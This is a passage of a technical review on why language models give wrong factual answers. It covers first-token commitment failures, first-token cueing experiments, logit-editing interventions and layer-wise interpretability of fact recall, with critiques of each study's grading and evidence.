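The George Washington Carver example doesn't seem to fit the paper's substring grading, which would normally accept any response that contains an accepted answer. "George Washington Carver" contains "George Washington", so it would count as correct and could not appear among the errors. The paper's other two examples of this kind have the same problem, because "Saint Petersburg Beach" contains "Saint Petersburg" and "New York Times" contains "New York".

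The researchers may have made up the examples as illustrations. Alternatively, the program may have checked whether the accepted answer contains the response. That rule would reject George Washington Carver, but it would also reject correct answers such as "Seattle, Washington" when the list has only "Seattle", and count them as divergences. Under the usual rule, a two-token match that still fails would have to be something like "University of Oxford" for "University of Cambridge", where the shared words are very little evidence of what the model knows.

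Correct answers can also be marked wrong because they are missing from the list of accepted answers. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) had people regrade answers to 301 NQ-Open questions. OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human grading. Much of that gap comes from long responses that contain the listed answer, which a substring match would accept. But the graders also treated "a virtual reality simulator" and "a virtual reality world" as the same answer. If only one is on the list, the other starts with the right tokens but fails the match, so it would count as a divergence.

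This seems to have affected many answers. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, which used a judge model for grading, Llama-3.1-70B Instruct scored 91% on TriviaQA and 54% on NQ-Open. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, the same model scored 44.7% on a mixture of the two, lower than its judge-graded score on NQ-Open, the harder dataset, alone. Qwen2.5-72B Instruct scored 84% and 45% with the judge, but 36.4% on the mixture. The prompts differed, and five solved examples probably helped the models in the judge-graded study, so grading may not explain the whole gap.

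Correct answers missing from the accepted list could also contribute to the trend with model size. A larger model gives more correct answers, so it has more chances to give one in a form that the list lacks. If such an answer starts with an accepted token, it is wrongly counted as a commitment failure. A person or a good judge model would have to regrade the divergences to find out how many there are.

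### The effect of instruction tuning

Yeom and colleagues attribute confident errors to instruction tuning. Their best evidence is the probability of the wrong token in selection failures. In instruction-tuned models, this probability rose with size, from 0.31 to 0.57 for Qwen and from 0.33 to 0.49 for Llama. It stayed near 0.30 in most base models, including Qwen2.5-72B (0.31) and Llama-3.1-70B (0.33). The largest Qwen model belongs to an older generation than the others, so size is not the only difference between them, but comparing the base and tuned versions of the same 72B model avoids that problem.

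So instruction tuning seems to make these wrong first tokens more probable. But commitment failures don't seem to require it. They made up 42% of errors in the base version of Qwen2.5-72B and 41% in the tuned version. For Llama-3.1-70B, the shares were 40% and 47%. The comparison also depends on the threshold, since both base models had higher shares than their tuned versions at 0.1 and lower shares at 0.4.

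The results for the smaller Qwen base models are inconclusive because these models often start with blank lines. In the 2B and 4B versions, a line break had a 93% to 99% probability at the first position, which left almost no probability for any answer. Their commitment failure rates of 1% and 2% therefore reflect formatting more than knowledge.

The researchers also looked for an effect inside the models by using each model's internal state, before it answered a multiple-choice question, to predict whether it would be right. They report that last-layer predictions were better for instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models than for base models, by an average of 0.08 AUC. However, the paper's detailed last-layer results give an average difference of only about 0.025, and the 9B base model did slightly better than its tuned version. The evidence that tuning changes the output probabilities is much stronger.

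### Answers in full sentences

When a model answers in a sentence, the commitment step comes later. In "The capital of France is Paris", the answer is the sixth word. Yeom and colleagues collected 500 full-sentence responses from Qwen3.5-9B Instruct, marked by hand where the answer appeared, and aligned the responses at that position.

The combined probability of the accepted first tokens was close to zero at every other position. This is expected, because the measure counts only tokens that begin the correct answer. It therefore shows where the model writes its answer, but not when the model settled on it. Entropy was a poor guide to the position of the commitment step. It peaked exactly there in only 20% of responses, and within one token of it in 32%.

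The paper gives two incompatible accounts of wrong answers from the same model with the same kind of prompt. According to the main text, the accepted first tokens had an average combined probability of 0.77 at the commitment step in wrong answers, compared with 0.92 in correct ones. According to the appendix, when the model answered wrongly, it assigned essentially no probability to the correct answer at any step and lacked the relevant knowledge.

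If the appendix is right, these sentences contain hardly any commitment failures. If the main text is right, the most probable token at that position must usually have been an accepted one, so most of the wrong answers would have started like a correct one. The same questions about shared beginnings and missing answers would then apply here as for the short responses. Either way, these sentences are not good evidence that the model knew the answer and wrote something else.

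### The first token of a false statement

A model's uncertainty can also reveal an error, without any list of correct answers. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, studied responses in which annotators had marked every false or unsupported passage. The responses came from three Llama 2 chat models and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had to summarise documents, describe data or answer questions from supplied text. The marked passages were typically six to eight tokens long.

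Snel and Oh tested how well the model's probabilities separate the tokens in these passages from all other tokens. For the first token of a passage, entropy gave an AUC close to 0.8. For later tokens, every measure they tried was only slightly better than chance. This is consistent with teacher forcing on edited facts, where a wrong first word makes the words after it easy to predict. A detector that averages uncertainty over the whole passage would therefore dilute the first token's uncertainty, which is the most useful value.

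The result is less reliable for a single response, because the first token's AUC varied widely between responses. Part of the difference may also arise because the start of a name or claim is often less predictable than its middle, whether it is true or false. Snel and Oh compared false passages with other text by position in the response, but they didn't compare the first tokens of false names with those of true ones.

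The first marked token isn't always where the error begins, either. An annotator who marks "Adam Levine" as false also marks "Adam", even though "Adam" would be the right first token for "Adam Smith". These models were also given the relevant documents, so the study doesn't test recall. For answers from memory, *On the Tip of the Tongue* found that first-token entropy predicted errors in all 16 models it tested.

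## What happens when the correct first token is supplied

A model that gives "Saint" a high probability might continue with Saint Basil's Cathedral or Saint Petersburg. One way to find out is to start the reply with the correct first token and let the model continue. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Tip of the Tongue*. The title refers to people who can't produce a word they know until someone gives them its first sound. Sok and colleagues use this as an analogy and don't claim that models work the same way.

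Ruscio and Thompson instead raised the correct token's score inside the model. Their paper has the same main title as the one by Sok and colleagues, who reported the first-token lengths in different scripts, the counts of gold answers that share a first token, and the judge-graded scores on TriviaQA and NQ-Open.

### First-token cueing

Each model received an instruction to give only the answer, followed by five solved questions and the test question. In the baseline condition, it answered by greedy decoding. In the cued condition, its reply already began with the first token of the dataset's main gold answer, as split by the model's own tokenizer. If the answer is Adam Smith and the first token is "Adam", the model still has to produce "Smith". A judge model then graded the whole reply against all accepted answers.

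Sok and colleagues tested 16 instruction-tuned models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The English questions came from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and WebQuestions, another set of real search questions. The main results leave out one-token answers, about a tenth of the questions, because there the cue is the whole answer. Seven of the 16 models show the pattern:

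| Model | Baseline errors | Errors the cue corrected | Correct answers the cue broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 270M | 10,875 | 21.6% | 37.2% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 10,554 | 31.9% | 19.3% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 9,253 | 32.7% | 18.8% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 5,936 | 48.6% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 4,628 | 46.3% | 5.5% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 4,006 | 44.5% | 4.8% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 3,058 | 46.7% | 4.2% |

The cue corrected between 40% and 49% of errors in 13 models and a smaller share in the three weakest (the first three in the table). Larger models made fewer errors, but the cue corrected about the same share of them at all but the smallest sizes.

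The cue also made some correct answers wrong. It changes nothing when the model would have started with the gold token anyway, so nearly all of these answers must originally have started with a different token, for example because they used another accepted name. For Llama-3.1 8B, the cue corrected about 2,140 errors and made about 420 correct answers wrong, which raised accuracy from 62% to 76%.

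The judge doesn't seem to have been lenient towards replies that start with the gold token. One of the researchers checked 200 replies by hand and agreed with the judge on 93%. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, the judge had rejected a correct answer, and nine of those 13 were cued replies.

When the answer was a single token, the cue contained the whole answer, yet cued accuracy ranged from 86% to 93%, partly because models kept writing. For example, Llama-3.1 8B turned "Colorado" into "Colorado River" and "Cow" into "Cowpox".

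On average, only 7.4% of the errors already began with the gold first token. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, 12% to 37% of instruction-tuned models' errors began with an accepted token. The figures aren't directly comparable, because that paper counted the first token of every listed name as accepted, but the gap is consistent with the suspicion that its string matching rejected many correct answers.

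### Longer prefixes and other scripts

Sok and colleagues also supplied increasingly long prefixes of the gold answer and recorded the shortest one that corrected each error. In every model with at least 3 billion parameters, one token was enough to correct 41% to 49% of errors. For Llama-3.1 8B, the first token alone corrected more errors than all longer prefixes combined. This test can't show that the first token matters more than the second, because every longer prefix also contains the first token.

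For the largest models, 15% to 19% of errors remained even when the reply began with the complete gold answer. Either the model extended the answer into something else, as with "Colorado River", or the judge rejected a correct reply.

The researchers repeated the main experiment with MKQA, a set of search questions translated into many languages. The cue improved every model in all seven languages they tested, but it helped less in languages that don't use the Latin script. For Qwen-2.5 72B, accuracy rose by 18.3 percentage points in English and 17.5 in Spanish, compared with 11.0 in Chinese, 10.0 in Japanese, 8.5 in Korean, 5.4 in Arabic and 3.7 in Russian.

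The likely reason is that some first tokens reveal more of the answer than others. Qwen's tokenizer starts 88% of the Russian answers with a single letter and 78% of the Chinese answers with a single character, but a Chinese character narrows down the answer much more than a Cyrillic letter does. The same pattern appears in English, where Qwen-2.5 72B gained 8.1 points by exact match when the first token was one character long and 16.6 points when it had four or more.

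### How much the token gives away

If longer tokens help more, some of the benefit must come from the information in the token. Sok and colleagues give the example of someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics but can easily guess Paris after hearing that it starts with "P". So if a model corrects its error when given the first token, that doesn't prove it had stored the fact.

In the simpler controls, a random first token lowered accuracy by 22.7 points on average, and a plausible but wrong one lowered the accuracy of two Llama-3.1 models by 7 to 15 points. Prefilling the phrase "Given the question, my answer is:" changed Llama-3.1 8B's accuracy by less than one point, so prefilling by itself doesn't help. These results can't separate knowledge from guessing, because a wrong start would lower a model's accuracy whether or not it knew the answer.

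A more informative comparison uses the model's own candidates. The researchers took the most probable first tokens, enough to cover 95% of the probability, and let the model complete each one. They counted the question as recovered if any completion was correct. This is an oracle, meaning that it needs the gold answer to pick the right completion. They then split the errors by whether any candidate could begin the gold answer:

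| Model | Gold start among the candidates? | Errors | Cue corrects | Oracle corrects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | yes | 2,004 | 54.0% | 63.0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | no | 2,624 | 40.4% | 24.8% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | yes | 1,265 | 49.6% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | no | 1,793 | 44.6% | 22.6% |

In about two fifths of the errors, the model's candidates included a suitable first token, but it produced a different one. This is some evidence of knowledge, although Llama-3.1 8B had nine or more candidates for a quarter of all questions, and with that many, one can be right by chance.

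In the other errors, supplying the correct first token fixed far more answers than an oracle choosing among the model's candidates could. The oracle still succeeds sometimes, probably because another accepted name starts with a different token. The objection is also strongest in these cases, because the supplied token adds an option to which the model had given little probability.

Sok and colleagues reply that if the cue worked by giving the answer away, it should have helped most when its token belonged to only one gold answer. The cue beat the oracle by about 8 points for those tokens and by 10 to 16 points for tokens shared by 2 to 20 answers. But the advantage almost vanished for tokens shared by more than 20 answers, as expected if the cue gives the answer away. A token shared by five answers in a dataset may also leave only one sensible answer to a particular question. This comparison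 therefore doesn't rule out guessing.

Their next argument is based on answers sampled without the cue. Each model answered each question 16 times, with reasoning. For Llama-3.1 8B, at least one of the 16 answers was correct for 77% of the errors that the cue corrected, compared with 59% of all errors. For the 70B model, the figures were 62% and 47%. The cue therefore often leads to an answer that the model can also reach without help. However, some questions are easier to guess, and a model would do better on those both with a cue and with 16 attempts.

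### The crossed-cue control

The best reply to the objection is to compare a correct first token with an equally plausible wrong one. Sok and colleagues took questions whose correct first token was not among the model's candidates and paired up the ones that had the same type of answer, such as a city. If the answers are Paris and London, the model continues each question once from "P" and once from "L", so each token is correct for one question and wrong for the other. This cancels out any effect of the token itself, such as "Leon" nearly always leading to "Leonardo".

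The researchers also matched the starts by probability. In the main results, the model's original probabilities for the correct and wrong starts were within a factor of about 2.7 of each other. If a cue only narrows the range of possible answers, the model should continue both starts with equal confidence. The researchers measured confidence by the average entropy of the continuation's tokens, with lower entropy meaning higher confidence.

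| Model | Questions | Correct start continued more confidently |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2,332 | 66.7% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 1,485 | 65.0% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 2,845 | 64.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 1,760 | 60.0% |

All four results are well above the 50% expected by chance. The models changed their original answer about equally often after a correct start and a wrong one, so a change of answer is little evidence of whether the start was right. However, they continued differently after a correct start than after a wrong one.

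This is good evidence that the token does more than give a hint, but the effect is modest. Suppose a model always continues the correct start more confidently when it has stored the fact, and otherwise favours either start at random. Storing only 20% to 33% of these facts would then be enough to produce the figures in the table.

The matching is also imperfect. A model assigned the answer types without human checks, and one type, "thing", is very broad, so some wrong starts may have suited their questions badly. When the researchers used narrower types for Llama-3.1 8B, the share of pairs that favoured the correct cues fell only from 72.2% to 68.8%, so poor matching by type probably doesn't explain most of the effect.

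### Why models rarely find the correct start

If a model is more confident in answers that start correctly, a program could in principle try many starts and keep the most confident answer. Sok and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1 8B. For each of the 26 letters and ten digits, they took the most probable token starting with that character and let the model complete the answer. At least one of the 36 answers was correct for 64.2% of questions, nearly as many as when the model was given the correct first token (64.9%).

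Choosing among the candidate answers without the gold answer mostly failed. Greedy decoding scored 50.0% by exact match. Picking the answer with the highest total probability raised this to 52.2%, slightly less than the 53.0% from beam search, a standard method that extends several partial answers at once. Picking by the continuation's probability alone lowered accuracy to 45.7%, because it replaced too many correct answers.

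The model's confidence separates a correct first character from an arbitrary one much better than from the wrong character the model would have chosen itself. When greedy decoding started with the wrong character, the model's confidence in the continuation from the correct character was higher than the median for the other 35 in 82.7% of cases. It was higher than the confidence in the continuation from the model's own wrong character in only 39.9%. The crossed-cue control did not test this second comparison, because its wrong starts came from other questions.

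Sok and colleagues conclude that choosing the correct first token will require outside evidence, such as retrieved documents. Until a method can choose that token without the gold answer, researchers can use first-token cueing to study errors but not to fix them.

### First-token entropy as a warning

A model's probabilities are more useful for detecting a possible error than for correcting it. Across the 16 models, first-token entropy separated correct from wrong answers with an AUC between 0.63 and 0.83. For Llama-3.1 8B on TriviaQA, first-token entropy did nearly as well as the average entropy of the whole answer, while the entropy of the second or third token did much worse. Snel and Oh likewise found that the first token of a false passage is the easiest to detect.

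Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, compared this signal with a more expensive method. They skip any opening punctuation or "Answer:", take the 100 most probable tokens at the first real answer position, and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1. If $H$ is the entropy of the result, first-token confidence is

$$\phi_{\text{first}} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log 100}.$$

The measure equals 1 when one token has all the probability and 0 when all 100 tokens are equally probable. The alternative method samples ten more answers, groups them by meaning, and counts how many agree with the original.

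On TriviaQA and PopQA, a set of questions about entities in Wikidata, first-token confidence had an average AUC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for agreement between samples. The difference was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset, so the two measures were about equally good. But first-token confidence requires generating only one answer, while agreement requires eleven. The test covered only three models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and Gabriel and Wang didn't compare first-token confidence with the probability of the whole answer.

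Alternative forms and shared beginnings also limit this signal. A split between "Saint" and "St" raises the entropy just as a split between "Paris" and "London" does, and a model may give "New" a high probability while its prediction for the next token is still split between "York" and "Jersey". No entropy threshold would catch the confident errors that Simhi and colleagues found.

First-token probabilities also partly predict which errors a cue will correct. Averaged over the 16 models, the results by the gold token's original rank were:

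| Rank of the gold first token | Share of errors | Corrected by the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4% | 5.5% |
| 2 to 5 | 21.6% | 65.5% |
| 6 to 50 | 30.0% | 50.7% |
| 51 to 1,000 | 27.4% | 37.5% |
| Below 1,000 | 13.6% | 30.3% |

The decline makes sense if a high rank reflects some knowledge of the answer. But the cue still corrected 30% of the errors in which more than a thousand tokens had ranked above the correct first token. The model was very unlikely to start those answers correctly on its own, and it is hard to tell how much of the correction came from stored knowledge and how much from the cue.

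### Raising the token's score inside the model

Ruscio and Thompson ask two separate questions about the correct first token. The *read* question is whether a method can decode it from the model's middle layers, which requires it to score higher than decoys (answers to other questions about the same relation). The *write* question is whether it ranks first at the output among tokens that contain a letter or digit.

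For output scores, they define the selection margin as

$$m = z_a - z_b,$$

where $z_a$ is the logit of the gold token and $z_b$ the logit of its strongest competitor. The model writes the gold token only if the margin is positive.

The researchers tested eight Llama, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 500 PopQA questions each. They counted a question as a failure if the model didn't rank the gold token first. They could read the gold token in 23% to 42% of failures with the logit lens, 33% to 43% with a lens fitted to each model, and 27% to 31% with a trained probe. A control probe trained on random labels still gave 10% to 15%, so some of these readings are probably false positives. All three methods agreed on only 10% to 16% of failures.

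The intervention acts on the final vector, just before the unembedding. Let $h$ be that vector and $u$ the direction that raises the gold token's logit, scaled to length 1. The product $u \cdot h$ measures the support for the token. Ruscio and Thompson took the median support $T$ from questions that the model had answered correctly and changed the vector to

$$h' = h + (T - u \cdot h)\,u.$$

The edit gives the gold token the support that a correct token typically has. With this edit, the models generated the gold first token in 82.7% to 92.5% of failures. A random change of the same size had almost no effect when the researchers recomputed the logits, and adjusting only the strongest competitor recovered at most 7.6%.

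The high recovery rate is expected, since the edit raises the gold token's score to a level that usually wins. The edit fails when a competitor's score is unusually high, and the researchers could predict nearly all of these cases from the unedited vector. The rate is therefore weak evidence of what the models know. When the researchers matched failures by their original margin, the edit recovered those with a gold token readable under the logit lens 7 to 16 points less often than those without one, although the difference was statistically clear in only five of the eight models.

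In an earlier version of the paper, Ruscio and Thompson reported that this edit almost never worked in Qwen2.5-3B and concluded that model families fail in different ways. They later found that their code had applied the final normalization step twice, which distorted the logits. With the corrected code, the edit recovers 90.7% of that model's failures, and they have withdrawn the claim about model families. They also changed the prompts and questions, so the coding error may not explain the whole difference.

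### From the first token to the full answer

The edit recovered the full answer in only 30.5% to 38.0% of the failures, far less often than it recovered the first token. Recovering more first tokens didn't reliably increase the number of correct full answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, a second edit that also adjusted the competitor raised first-token recovery from 84.6% to 90.5%, but the share of correct full answers fell from 38.0% to 36.9%.

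Some of these continuations may have completed a different name with the same beginning. Ruscio and Thompson recorded whether the recovered token was shared with another answer, but not which name the model then wrote.

These figures look much worse than those of Sok and colleagues, yet the two interventions do nearly the same thing. Ruscio and Thompson edit the vector after the last layer, so the edit affects later steps only through the token the model writes. When the edit succeeds, the model continues as if someone had prefilled that token. The difference in results must therefore come mostly from the questions, the grading and the denominators.

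Two instruction-tuned models appear in both studies, which allows a direct comparison:

| Model | Cue: errors corrected | Edit: full answers correct, all failures | Edit: upper limit where the first token was recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 48.6% | 35.1% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-3B Instruct | 42.4% | 31.2% | 35% |

The last column divides the correct full answers by the recovered first tokens. This ratio is an upper limit because some correct answers may start with a different token, for example when the model gives another accepted name. Cueing always supplies the gold token, so this column is the fairer comparison. Using it narrows the gap by about a fifth for the Llama model and about a third for the Qwen model.

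The two studies also count errors differently. Sok and colleagues count wrong full answers, including the few that already begin with the correct token, which the cue can't change. Ruscio and Thompson count wrong first tokens, so 2% to 5% of their failures were correct answers that started with another accepted name. Neither effect is large enough to matter much.

The choice of questions probably matters most. Llama-3.2-3B Instruct answered 52% of the English questions correctly in the cueing study but only 19% of the PopQA questions. Gabriel and Wang found a similar contrast for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 64% on TriviaQA and 27% on PopQA. A model that misses most of the questions in a dataset is more likely to lack the facts, in which case a correct first token can't help much. Ruscio and Thompson also required an accepted name to appear in the reply, whereas the judge in the cueing study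 could accept a paraphrase. But they kept one-token answers, which should have made full answers easier.

Ruscio and Thompson did find some failures where the model clearly could produce the answer. They asked each question in four slightly different formats and looked for cases where one format succeeded and another failed. When they copied the internal state from the successful prompt into the failing one, about three quarters of the way through the network, the gold token ranked first in 56% to 89% of cases. When they copied the state from a different question, it ranked first in at most 12%. The successful prompt didn't contain the answer, so this is better evidence of stored knowledge than a correction that uses the gold token. But they found only 18 to 45 such cases per model among 500 questions, so small format changes rarely turned a failure into a success.

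Sok and colleagues conclude that the errors they can correct "are decided at the first answer token", while Ruscio and Thompson claim only to explain how an answer begins. Ruscio and Thompson's narrower claim fits both sets of results better. A wrong first token usually rules out the correct answer, unless another accepted name for it starts with that token. But supplying the correct first token left more than half of the errors uncorrected in every model in both studies, and some of the corrections may have been good guesses.

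## How deep in the network each answer token is settled

Researchers mostly use two methods to study where in the network a model settles on each answer token. A lens, such as the logit lens, shows the layer at which the answer token becomes the top prediction. Patching, as in causal tracing, copies an internal vector from one run of the model into another and measures the effect on the output. In most of these studies, the measured output is the score of a single token.

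Both methods have limits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that a lens shows at most what information someone could recover from a vector, which the model may not use. Patching does show what affects the output, but only the output that the researcher scores. If the researcher scores only the token "Wash", a component that only helps the model choose between "Washington" and "Washburn" at the next step will look unimportant.

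### Storage claims based on one-token answers

Meng and colleagues measured the probability of the correct object token in their causal tracing experiments. From the results, they proposed that MLPs in the middle layers store facts about a subject and retrieve them at the last token of its name. They also conjectured that any one of these MLPs could store any fact equally well.

Later studies dispute how precisely causal tracing can locate a fact, even when the answer is one token. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced "Paris" with three prompts about the Eiffel Tower. Tracing pointed to layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) repeated the GPT-2 XL experiment with paired prompts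 about different facts instead of random noise, and the peak in the middle layers became much weaker.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for every layer that has to process the subject's name. For example, in the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they froze the vectors for "Angela Merkel" at one layer, so that all later layers received the same vectors. They looked for the earliest layer where they could do this and the model would still answer "German". On average, this was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B.

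Not every layer up to that point was necessary. The smallest sets of layers Hochman and colleagues found contained about six layers in Llama and eight in Qwen (counting the input embedding), and 33% of the Llama sets and 79% of the Qwen sets skipped at least one layer. For about four fifths of the facts, a second and usually deeper set also worked. This is good evidence that facts are not stored at a single layer, although the researchers say it is unclear whether models use the second set when nobody intervenes. All 2,000 facts they tested per model had one-token answers.

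### Answers of one, two and three tokens

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, compared answers of different lengths. They used the tuned lens, which transforms the vector $h^l$ at layer $l$ before applying the model's final normalization and its unembedding matrix $W_U$:

$$\text{TunedLens}(h^l) = W_U\,\text{Norm}(A_l h^l + b_l).$$

The parameters $A_l$ and $b_l$ are trained separately for each layer so that the lens predicts the model's final output as closely as possible. This makes the lens more reliable than the logit lens in early layers.

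The facts came from MQuAKE, a dataset for testing knowledge editing, with prompts such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in". For each correct answer token, Gupta and colleagues recorded the earliest layer at which the lens ranked it first. One-token answers appeared around layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama3-8B, both of which have 32 layers. The first token of a longer answer appeared around layer 25 in both models. Later tokens appeared at much earlier layers. For three-token answers in Pythia, the first token appeared at about layer 27 on average, the second at 20 and the third at 12. The pattern was similar when the researchers recorded the layer after which a token kept its rank.

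This fits the evidence from edited models that a correct beginning makes the rest of an answer easy to predict. However, the first and second tokens in this comparison mostly come from different facts. For two-token answers, Pythia's average covers 353 first tokens but 2,085 second tokens, and Llama3-8B's covers 1,086 and 2,378. These counts would be equal if the researchers had used only fully correct answers, so they probably checked each token separately, with the correct earlier tokens supplied. In that case, at least 83% of Pythia's second tokens would come from answers whose first token it got wrong.

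Word frequency may also explain part of the pattern. In Pythia's first layer, more than 75% of the lens's top predictions are among the ten most common tokens. Words such as "the" become the top prediction around layer 5, and nouns and verbs around layer 20. The "of" in "University of Oxford" would therefore appear early even if the choice of university were not yet settled. Comparing first and later tokens that are equally common would show how much of the pattern is due to frequency.

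Gupta and colleagues checked their result with what they call early exiting. At each layer, they counted how often the lens's top token matched the model's final prediction. In early layers, the two matched much more often for the last token of a two- or three-token answer than for the first. But this check applies the same lens to the same vectors, so it nearly repeats the first measurement.

The researchers checked the lens independently with multiple-choice questions. The lens suggests that a model first moves all the option letters to the top of its token ranking, usually in the first half of its layers, and then chooses among them. To test this, the researchers copied the internal state from a sentiment question, with the options "positive" and "negative", into an MMLU question. When they copied it at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter, but when they copied it at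 a late layer, the model answered "positive" or "negative". The switch came roughly where the lens predicted in three of the four models, but not in Llama3-8B. These results support the lens reasonably well, though only for one-token answers.

### Longer answers or less familiar ones

Gupta and colleagues suggest that longer answers need more layers because the model has to anticipate the remaining tokens. Another explanation is that longer answers are less familiar. Tokenizers reserve single tokens for common strings, so one-token answers are more likely to be well-known countries or languages, while longer ones include more people and organisations.

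Gupta and colleagues' analysis of wrong answers is evidence against length as the reason longer correct answers take more layers than one-token answers. Their main results use only correct answers because it's hard to tell where a wrong one ends. After "The capital of USA is", for example, a model might write "New York and it is awesome" or "the best city in the world". For the extra analysis, Gemini 2.5 picked out the wrong answers that stated a fact and marked where each one ended. In these answers, the first token still took more layers than later ones, but multi-token answers didn't take more layers than one-token answers. A wrong three-token name requires as much anticipation as a correct one, so if length alone were the cause, wrong answers would show the difference too. Gupta and colleagues suggest that wrong facts take less effort to recall, but then the cause would be the difficulty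 of the fact rather than the length of the answer.

Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, examined the effects of length and familiarity separately for names that a model reads. They took the vector at the last token of a name, such as the "t" of "Mand-el-bro-t", and fed it back into the model with a second, trained vector that prompted the model to write out the whole name. They grouped the names by number of tokens and by how often they appeared in the Pile, a large collection of training text. Frequency was the main influence on whether the model reproduced the name, although frequent names also tend to have fewer tokens.

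These are names in a prompt, not answers that a model is about to produce, so the result doesn't directly explain why longer answers appeared later in the lens, but it makes familiarity a more plausible cause. A direct test would compare equally frequent one-token and three-token answers from the same relation.

Morand and colleagues also found that the last token's vector often doesn't contain the whole name. Phi-2 reproduced 64% of names exactly from that vector alone, but 93% when it could also copy from the original text. Exact matching counts "New York City" as wrong if the text said "NYC". For random three-token sequences, the best result from the vector alone was 9%, so the model seems to treat names specially.

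In causal tracing, the strongest effect is usually at the last token of the subject's name. In some traces by Meng and colleagues, an earlier token mattered more, such as "Windows" in "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric". Hochman and colleagues tried to read the subject's full name from its last token at the layers they had identified as necessary. They succeeded for only 13% of the facts in Llama and 9% in Qwen, although the models had answered all of them correctly. A model can apparently recall a fact about a subject without a complete, readable copy of the subject's name at that position.

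### The relation before the entity

In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) changed the model's internal state while it recalled a fact, which Gupta and colleagues did not do. In "The capital of France is", the relation is capital-of and the entity is France. Agarwal copied the vector at the last position of one prompt into the same position and layer of another, then checked which answer the model generated.

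To test the relation, the copied vector came from "The official language of France is". If the capital prompt then produced "French", the vector had carried the relation. To test the entity, the vector came from "The capital of Japan is", and the expected answer was "Tokyo". Agarwal tested every second layer and defined the onset as the first tested layer where copying worked more than 40% of the time both there and at the next tested layer.

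| Model | Number of layers | Relation onset | Entity onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 |

The relation came first in every model and at every threshold from 20% to 50%. The size of the gap is less certain. For Llama-3.2-3B, it was 12 layers at the 40% threshold but 4 at 50%.

Agarwal also copied vectors between prompts that differed in both country and relation, for example from "The official language of Japan is" into the prompt about the capital of France. At the most effective middle layer, the models gave the language of the receiving prompt's country ("French") in 79% to 86% of cases and the source prompt's answer ("Japanese") in at most 11%. In late layers, the source prompt's answer was more common. This is strong evidence that the vector at the last position carries the relation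 before it carries a specific answer. Geva and colleagues had found the same order by blocking attention.

In another experiment, Agarwal copied the vector at the country's position. In early and middle layers, this changed the answer in 90% to 100% of cases, while copying the vector at the last position almost never did. Agarwal concludes that the model has the entity information early and moves it to the last position later. But replacing the vector for "France" in the first few layers is almost the same as typing "Japan" in the prompt, so the changed answer doesn't show that the model has already retrieved "Tokyo" in those layers.

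The paper doesn't establish that all the answers are single tokens. Agarwal scored the first answer that greedy decoding produced, and checked the rank and lead of its first token. The examples, such as "Paris" and "Tokyo", are short, but the paper gives no results by answer length. The method mainly tests the first token, because the copied vector is at the position that predicts it. The 171 test items include plurals, past tenses and other word forms, and only 78 concern capitals, languages or chemical symbols.

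Three of the studies used closely related Llama models with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, so their results are roughly comparable:

| Event | Layer |
|---|---|
| The subject's name needs no more processing (Hochman and colleagues) | 5 on average |
| The relation controls the answer (Agarwal) | 10 |
| The entity controls the answer (Agarwal) | 20 |
| A one-token answer ranks first in the lens (Gupta and colleagues) | about 20 |
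| The first token of a longer answer ranks first in the lens (Gupta and colleagues) | about 25 |

The layer 5 result concerns the subject's position and the layer 20 result concerns the end of the prompt, so the two are compatible. The agreement between the two studies at layer 20 is encouraging because one intervened in the model and the other only read its vectors.

The late appearance of longer answers is harder to interpret. A token ranks first only once it scores higher than every other token, which may happen well after the model has retrieved the fact. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that layers in the second half of a model mostly refine the output probabilities and have little influence on what later layers compute. The first token of a longer answer may therefore rank first only at layer 25 because other tokens have similar scores, rather than because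 the model retrieves the fact later.

### Suppressing earlier answers in a list

Answering a question with several correct answers involves a mechanism that a one-answer test can't show. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. They applied the logit lens separately to the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks in each layer.

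Suppose the model has already written "Beijing" and now needs a second Chinese city. In the middle layers, attention carries information about China to the last position. From those layers on, the MLPs raise the scores of all three cities that end up in the list, including Beijing. Around layer 28 of 32, attention to the earlier answer starts to lower the score of "Beijing", and the MLPs lower it further, so "Shanghai" ends up with the highest score. Yan and Jia call this promote-then-suppress.

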